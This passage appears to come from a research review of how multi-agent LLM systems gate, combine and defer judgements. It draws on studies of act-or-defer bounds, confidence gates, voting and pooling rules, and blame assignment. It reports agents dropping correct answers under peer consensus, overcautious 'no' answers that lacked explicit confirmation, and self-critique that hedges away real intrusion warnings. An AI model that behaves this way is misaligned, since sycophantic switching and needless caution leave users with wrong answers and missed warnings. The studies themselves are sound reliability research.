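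Wang, Xie and colleagues, in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, start from the number of wrong actions a user will tolerate. After each round of debate, their system finds similar situations in calibration data, where the right answers are known. It calculates a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right, and acts only if the bound is above a threshold. Otherwise it continues or hands the case to a person. The tolerated rate of wrong actions is

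β = δ + α + ε,

where δ allows for failures of calibration, α for the remaining risk of acting and ε for what the system's simplified description of the debate leaves out.

On the benchmarks where the system acted at all, it handled up to 84% of cases without a person and was right in up to 96% of the cases where it acted. It used only 9–12% of its allowance for wrong actions, so it was much more careful than the user had asked it to be, and some of the cases it deferred were probably safe to act on. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about how well the calibration data represent new cases. The researchers don't claim to beat thresholds tuned afterwards for each task, but their method lets a user choose the threshold in advance and check the reasoning behind it.

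These gates all control when an answer gets more effort. A test for the deliberation cascade would use them to control self-critique by the sub-agents in a hierarchy. It should include a gate that opens at random just as often, because any gate that halves the number of critiques might recover half the loss just by reducing them. Confidence is useful for choosing which answers to critique only if a gate based on it does better than the random one.

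### The objection from self-knowledge

The main objection to gating is that a system can't block harmful revisions without knowing whether its first answer was right. Hu makes this argument in *One Axis, No Brake* about agents that change their answers after learning that other agents disagree.

When an agent changes its answer, the change does harm if the first answer was right, and otherwise either corrects the answer or replaces one wrong answer with another. To block only the harmful changes, a gate therefore has to pick out exactly the cases in which the first answer was right. Among changed answers, then, the gate can't be better than the agent's knowledge of its own correctness, whether it uses stated confidence, internal probabilities or any other score.

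One of Hu's examples is a question about why an ice cube melts in someone's hand. Qwen correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched after being shown that three other agents had chosen the reverse. To block that switch, a gate would have had to identify the original answer as correct.

The same reasoning applies to self-critique. A doubt about a report's correctness is unfounded exactly when the report is correct, so a gate that passes on only well-founded doubts has to distinguish wrong reports from correct ones. Moving the gate ahead of the critique leaves the same problem, because the system then has to judge the first answer without the critique.

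How much this matters depends on how well models know when they are right. Hu scored this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six families of mostly small open models, the best available signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, with an average of about 0.72. A confidence gate stopped about 95% of harmful changes but also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Combining several signals didn't help, and a 72-billion-parameter model did no better than models half its size or smaller. Adjusting a model's internal activity along the direction associated with correctness changed how often it switched answers, but harmful and beneficial switches rose and fell together.

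Hu also tried to predict which changes were harmful from the reasons the model gave for making them, but the score was 0.46, no better than chance. If that held for sub-agents' reports, an orchestrator couldn't separate good doubts from bad ones by reading the explanations. However, the test used a simple word-count classifier, and a language model might do better.

The argument is sound within its limits, but "no brake" overstates the result. A gate can be useful without separating the cases perfectly, and a score of 0.89 is high enough to help. The models are also old. *Correction or Manipulation?* tests a current model, GPT-6 Luna Pro, on nearly the same problem. The model's d′ of 1.63 corresponds to about 0.88 on Hu's scale under standard assumptions, which is close to the top of Hu's range. This is a single result, but it suggests that current models have useful though incomplete self-knowledge.

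### Ways around the limit

The most direct response to Hu's limit is to give the gate new information. The limit applies to signals the agent already has, and an outside check, such as looking at the server's backup schedule, adds a new one. Shin tested a method of this kind on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. A checker compared each small claim in an answer with outside evidence instead of looking for agreement with other agents. Variants of this method gave better trade-offs between cost and faithfulness to the evidence than debate did.

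Hu also recommends better calibration, but its benefit is limited. Rescaling confidence scores so that answers scored at 70% are right 70% of the time leaves the answers in the same order, so the gate separates right from wrong exactly as well as before. Rescaling does help the designer choose a threshold, because the threshold can then be based on the costs. Calibration data can change the order if they show, for example, that an agent's confidence is reliable about servers but not about office computers. The method of comparing each case with similar past cases can use such differences.

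Hu also suggests that the agent state in advance what would justify changing its mind. For example, before critiquing its alarm, the sub-agent could write that it will withdraw the alarm only if the program appears in the backup schedule. A vague worry would then not justify withdrawing it. In an early test, comparing agents' later reasons with such commitments revealed some harmful changes that a classifier had missed, but Hu treats the result as preliminary.

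The other agents' independence also matters. A unanimous but wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a panel with mixed opinions, so an orchestrator should avoid presenting several copies of one opinion as a consensus.

### How a gate can suppress a real warning

A gate before the hand-off carries a risk that critique alone does not. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes such a gate for systems that search software for security holes. A fixed program first confirms or rejects the findings it can. A small, fast model then scores the rest by impact, and its verdict is final if the score is above a high threshold or below a low one. Uncertain findings get a fuller automatic assessment, and those that stay ambiguous go to a large language model, which takes up to three seconds and costs between 2 and 10 cents. Any still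 unsettled go to a person, at about $15 each.

The order makes sense because most of the deliberation goes to unclear cases. But findings that score below the low threshold never reach the large model or the person, so if the small model is confidently wrong about a new kind of attack, no later stage can correct it.

The range of scores Hu measured gives an idea of how many warnings such a gate might lose. Suppose the confidence scores for real and false findings are normally distributed with the same spread, and the designer sets the threshold to remove 80% of the false findings.

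| How well confidence separates real from false findings (0.5 is chance) | Real warnings lost |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | 63% |
| 0.72 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 19% |

At Hu's average of 0.72, the gate would discard half of the real warnings along with most of the false ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Dropping every finding with less than 80% confidence makes sense only if passing on a false finding does four times as much harm as missing a real one. When a needless restore does little harm, the threshold should be far lower, as in the earlier 8% example.

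Self-critique can make the loss worse if it comes before the gate. Suppose a sub-agent is 85% sure of an intrusion and a critique lowers this to 75% without any new evidence. With an 80% threshold, the warning never reaches the orchestrator. The team still fails to act, but an investigator looking for excessive qualifications in the team's messages would find none. A safer gate would send the orchestrator every finding with potentially serious consequences, whatever its score, and log the findings it withholds so that someone can check a sample for real warnings.

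## Tests of rules for combining several agents' judgements

A gate that drops low-confidence findings also drops some real warnings. An aggregation rule, a fixed procedure for combining several agents' judgements into one, keeps every judgement and sets its weight in advance, so the orchestrator doesn't have to guess how seriously to take "this may be a false alarm".

### Five rules

Suppose three agents each estimate the probability that an intruder controls a server. There are at least five common ways to combine their estimates:

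- A majority vote turns each estimate into a yes or a no and picks the side with more votes.
- A confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence behind each answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the winning answer as the y with the largest Σ w(cⱼ)·1[vⱼ = y], where vⱼ is agent j's vote, cⱼ is its confidence, and w corrects for models that overstate or understate their confidence.
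- A linear pool averages the probabilities, p(y) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(y), with weights that add up to one.
- A logarithmic pool multiplies them, p(y) ∝ Π pᵢ(y)^wᵢ, and rescales the results to add up to one.
- Bayesian updating multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each agent's message.

The table applies all five rules to estimates of 90%, 45% and 45%, with each estimate weighted equally in the pools. The last row is for a case where intruders control 10% of servers and each agent started from that figure, then saw separate evidence.

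| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | No intruder, by two votes to one |
| Confidence-weighted vote | No intruder, by 1.10 to 0.90 |
| Linear pool | 60% chance of an intruder |
| Logarithmic pool | 65% |
| Bayesian updating | 99.8% |

Both votes count an estimate of 45% as a no. But an agent that started at 10% and arrived at 45% has found evidence of an intruder, and when three agents have each found separate evidence, an intruder is almost certain. If all three had read the same log, 99.8% would be far too high and an average would be more sensible. The right rule therefore depends on where the estimates came from, which can't be worked out from the estimates alone.

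The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one agent's estimate is extreme. If three agents put the probability that something is wrong at 90%, 90% and 0.1%, the linear pool gives 60% and the logarithmic pool 30%. Under a logarithmic pool, a single agent that is almost certain nothing is wrong can nearly veto the others.

### A habitual doubter

In the Bayesian orchestrator that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, a program learns from past cases how often each agent sends a given kind of message when a problem is real and when it isn't. When agent i sends message z, the program updates its belief r about the truth y:

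new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × pᵢ(z | y)^αᵢ,

where pᵢ(z | y) is the learned frequency and αᵢ is a reliability weight. A weight below one weakens the message.

In this example, 10% of answers have a real problem. Agent A flags 60% of real problems and 55% of sound answers, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.09. Agent B, like the agents in the earlier flag example, flags 70% of real problems and 20% of sound answers, which gives a ratio of 3.5. The results below assume that the two agents judge independently and that both reliability weights are one.

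| Who flagged the answer | Probability of a real problem | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 14% |
| Only B | 26% | 11% |
| Only A | 4.3% | 41% |
| Neither | 3.6% | 34% |

A's flag raises the probability of a real problem from 26% to 30% when B has also flagged the answer, and hardly at all when B hasn't. An orchestrator that uses the Bayesian rule and holds back answers with a probability above 15% will stop the quarter of answers that B flagged. One that holds back every flagged answer will stop two-thirds of all answers, mostly because of A. It will catch 88% of real problems instead of 70%, but it will also stop 64% of sound answers instead of 20%. The Bayesian rule doesn't limit how often A can object, and it will give A's objections more weight if A's record improves.

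The reliability weight α can also correct for repeated flags. Suppose the program asks B twice, with the same model and prompt, and B flags the answer both times. Counting both flags in full raises the probability to 58%. If the first flag guaranteed the second, the probability should still be 28%, and setting α to one half for each flag gives that result.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest lowering an agent's weight as its past prediction errors add up. As written, their formula uses the total error rather than the average, so an agent that the orchestrator consults often would lose influence simply because it has made more predictions. Using the average would avoid this. They argue for a design and report no experiments, so the evidence on combining judgements has to come from tests of simpler rules.

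### Independent votes and deliberation

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, compared voting with deliberation on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on real events. Three models (a GPT model, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) read the same search results and judged whether each event had happened. In one arm, they answered separately and a rule combined their answers. In the other, each model read the other two models' reasoning, could revise its answer once, and then voted.

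| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Deliberation, then majority vote | 76.11% |

The two voting rules disagreed on only eight questions. The weighted vote was right on seven of them, but eight questions are too few to show that it is better. Disagreements are bound to be rare when the weights are raw confidence scores, because a lone dissenter wins only if its score is higher than the other two agents' scores combined.

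Deliberation did much worse than either independent voting or the best single model, but nearly all of the gap was there before the models read each other's reasoning. With their revisions undone, the three models were right about 75% to 76% of the time, compared with 81% to 82% for the same models in the other arm. The two arms used different prompts, which may explain the difference. The revision counts also don't support Kota's explanation that a confident but mistaken model talks the others out of correct answers. Models changed their answers only 88 times in the whole experiment, spoiling 45 correct answers and repairing 43 wrong ones. The experiment shows that independent votes work about as well as the best single model, but it provides little evidence on whether deliberation does harm.

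If the three models' errors were independent, a majority vote would reach about 91% accuracy. The actual vote fell well short because the models made many of the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. One shared mistake looks a lot like over-caution. Asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, all three models concluded from the sources that the cuts would probably pass that mark, but answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law. The correct answer was yes, and no voting rule could have produced it because all three models voted no.

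The models were still more accurate when they agreed. When all three gave the same answer with high average confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split, they were right about 58% of the time, and high average confidence made no difference. Kota suggests automatically settling the unanimous, confident cases, which made up 47% of the total, and sending the rest to people.

### Weights learned from known answers

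Agents can be tested first and weighted by their results instead of by their own confidence scores, as the risk analyst Roger Cooke proposed for human experts. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, apply a version of Cooke's method to language models. Each model answers some questions with known answers and assigns a probability to every option. Its score s on a subject is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. Its weight is proportional to exp(τs), where τ sets how strongly the weights favour higher-scoring models. The models' probabilities are then combined in a linear pool, which is a weighted average.

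With τ = 1, the setting in the main tests, the weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to correct answers. A model that puts 99% on the right answer nine times and 1% on it the tenth time gets the same weight as one that puts about 63% on the right answer every time. The method therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily and habitual hedging fairly lightly.

| Panel and questions | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal averaging | Learned weights |
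|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, general knowledge (MMLU) | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Three strong models, harder version (MMLU-Pro) | 87.8% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.5% | 92.3% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

Learned weights made little difference with three strong models and helped more when the panel was mixed. Even then, the best single model did slightly better than the weighted panel on the harder questions, so a designer who knows which agent is best may not need a panel.

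The method did best against agents that were unreliable on only one subject. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to three real models and made the artificial ones confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, a majority vote was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a single weight per expert across all subjects and 88.9% for learned weights that varied by subject. An agent that raises sound doubts about servers and baseless ones about office computers would likewise need a separate weight for each subject.

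Small test sets were nearly enough, since accuracy on the harder questions with seven models rose only from 85.9% with five known answers per subject to 87.4% with fifty. But every question was multiple choice, and the artificial experts were random, biased towards one option or confidently wrong. None was a habitual doubter, so the study doesn't show how well the method handles the kind of agent that matters most for a deliberation cascade. The weights also don't account for overlap between models, so three copies of one model would each get full weight.

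### When agents read one another's suspicions

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), a study of blame, appears to come closest to measuring doubts as they spread between agents. It asked the members of a failed team which component had caused the failure. In the largest system, 12 agents act as an investment firm. Some collect market data and news, others argue for or against buying a stock, and others debate the risk before a final decision. The researchers planted one fault in each session, such as a News Analyst that invents a corporate scandal, and ran 102 sessions with each of three models.

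Every agent voted in private. It could accuse any number of the system's 15 components or none, and a program returned the component with the most support. The researchers took this vote under four conditions:

1. The agent had seen only its own log of the session.
2. It had also written an assessment of its own conduct and of anything odd it had noticed in others.
3. It had also read a summary of everyone's assessments, including a list of components that more than one agent had flagged.
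4. It had also questioned the other agents.

The table shows how often the result was correct, next to a single outside model that read the whole session.

| Model | Outside judge | Log only | Own assessment | Everyone's assessments | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

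Assessing their own conduct made the agents better at this task, or at least no worse. The smallest model accused 7.6 components per vote when it had only the log, but 0.5 after assessing itself, because more than half of its votes then named nobody. Having every agent critique itself evidently doesn't always multiply doubts. However, these agents could check their suspicions against a record of what had happened.

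Accuracy fell when the agents read each other's assessments. Each session contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported company results from after the simulated date, and most agents mentioned it. An agent voting alone usually ignored it and named whatever looked most serious. After reading that most of the other agents had flagged the Fundamentals Analyst, which used that feed, it tended to keep its original answer and add the analyst. In 82% of GPT-OSS 120B's votes and 36% of DeepSeek's, the agent added a component that was not at fault and kept the one that was. For both models, about half of all sessions went from a correct result to a wrong one, and none went from wrong to correct.

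Agreement rose at the same time. DeepSeek's agents never voted unanimously after making their own assessments, but they did so in 55% of sessions after reading everyone's. An orchestrator that took unanimity as a sign of reliability would have become more confident as the team became less accurate.

Unlike people in an informational cascade, these agents kept their own judgement and hedged. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the shared assessments led agents to answer what looked odd in the session instead of what caused the failure. A network-defence team could make a similar shift, listing everything that might be wrong with restoring a server instead of deciding whether to restore it.

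When the agents questioned one another, they were no longer unanimous, but they did not return to their independent judgements. Their votes became longer and less exact, and accuracy only partly recovered for the two larger models. Questioning also used four to six times as many tokens as independent voting.

The fall in accuracy was much less general than the rise in agreement. The researchers also tested 121 failures from an existing benchmark and a team of agents that plans physiotherapy for children. When agents read each other's assessments, agreement again rose with all three models, but accuracy barely changed. Neither set had a prominent red herring like the data feed. Sharing suspicions seems to do serious harm when many agents notice the same irrelevant thing, and a stock reservation such as "this may be a false alarm" would be another such thing.

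The original rule gave a vote slightly more weight the closer it came to accusing only the voter's own component. Replacing it with a plain count changed no result in any test. The researchers suggest dividing each vote by the number of components it names, so that long lists count for less. This would have a limited effect, because a vote for both the culprit and the analyst supports them equally whatever its weight, and only votes that name one without the other can separate them. Asking each agent for a single cause or an explicit abstention looks more promising, as does leaving out the list of components that several agents flagged. Nobody has tested these changes yet.

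This still differs from a deliberation cascade in several ways. The agents were explaining a failure after it had happened, there was no penalty for delay, and the result was a wrong accusation rather than a failure to act. The doubts also concerned a real anomaly. But the experiment changed only what agents had read before they voted, so it is much better evidence about how doubts spread than a comparison of two whole teams.

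### Discounting agreement after agents have talked

If communication can produce false agreement, a rule could try to estimate how much of the agreement is real. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this called CAGE-CAL, which is unrelated to the CAGE-2 simulator. The paper begins with two ways the share of agents behind an answer can mislead. Agents that are wrong often give different answers, so a correct answer may win with a small share and look doubtful. Communication can also lead agents to agree on one wrong answer, making it look reliable.

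Their method compares two runs of the same agents on the same question, one in which they communicate and one in which each answers alone. It represents each run as a graph whose links record who could read whom and which agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. The graph also groups agents that share a model family, a role or an answer. A trained network uses both graphs to estimate the probability that the team's answer is correct.

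Huang and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions and five layouts, including a debate, a chain and a hub with spokes, which resembles an orchestrator with sub-agents.

| Method | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Ranking of right answers above wrong ones (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 18.0 points | 0.73 |
| Rescaled vote share | 7.0 points | 0.73 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 points | 0.84 |

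Simple rescaling closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The better ranking is more valuable because it means the method separated some false agreement from real agreement. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the graph of the team as it communicated. Adding the run without communication raised the ranking score by less than 0.01, so the method might do nearly as well without that second run.

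The method also worked on layouts that were not in the network's training data, with a gap of 6.6 points and a ranking score of 0.82. But it needs many past questions with known answers, and it assumes that every question has one right answer. The choice between restoring a server now and waiting one more turn doesn't fit that assumption well.

### Labels for objections, evidence and confidence

All these rules depend on identifying what kind of statement an agent has made. In free text, an unsupported objection can look just like a report of new evidence. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) gives agents a format with 14 labelled moves, including challenging another agent's proposal, making a point based on evidence and changing one's own position. Agents also record their confidence. The system ends by producing a decision, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions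 for reopening the question.

In the network example, the orchestrator would receive a sub-agent's worry about a backup job as a challenge without evidence, and a look at the server's backup schedule as evidence. The orchestrator could then give the challenge the small weight that its track record justifies and act on the evidence. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for resolving doubts between agents.

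Prakash's results don't show that the labels help. Four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on 45 tasks, such as designing software and analysing policy, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The full system scored 8.24. A version without the labels scored 8.32 on 25 tasks, which is no real difference. A single agent scored 8.84, and the full system used about 62 times as many tokens. The full system scored higher than the single agent on problems where each perspective held only part of the information (9.56 against 9.25), but lower on routine tasks (5.39 against 7.88).

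These scores measure the quality of the final document, not whether a reader gave less weight to an unsupported challenge than to evidence, which is the purpose of labels in a hierarchy. The labels could serve that purpose without improving a policy report. Passing confidence scores between agents also carries a risk because, as Lin and colleagues point out, models tend to give way to a confident message, and a score may add to the pressure.

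### What every rule needs

A rule that weights agents by reliability needs a record of how often each one has been right, and how long that record must be depends on its purpose. Agent A flags 60% of real problems and 55% of sound answers, so it would take about 1,500 of each to show that its flags carry any information. But fifty of each would typically place its likelihood ratio between about 0.8 and 1.5, which is enough to stop an orchestrator from treating the ratio as 3.5. These records are easy to collect in a simulator, because the program tracks which machines the attacker controls. A company that rarely suffers a break-in may have no real cases to learn from.

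The agents also have to be at least partly independent, which they often aren't in a hierarchy. In the recorded Devstral run, a rule that treated the ActionChooser's confidence as a second opinion would have counted the Planner's view twice. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results suggest collecting each agent's judgement before it reads anyone else's. That is easy for a vote but awkward when one agent's job is to act on another's report.

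Finally, the agents have to keep behaving as they did when the record was made. If switching on self-critique made them flag more freely, the rule would still use the old weights. A new model, prompt or kind of task could cause the same problem. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend checking predictions against outcomes continuously and weakening every update when the two diverge.

None of these tests used CAGE-2 or any other team with a measured deliberation cascade. In a fairly simple first test, researchers could count how often the Analyst gives each severity grade to compromised and to clean machines, separately with and without self-critique. They could then show the Planner the resulting probability that a machine is compromised instead of the raw grade. If the team with critique recovered its lost points, the Planner had been misreading the Analyst's grades. If the Planner kept waiting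 despite an accurate probability, the fault would lie in how it weighs the downsides of acting, which no rule for combining judgements can correct.
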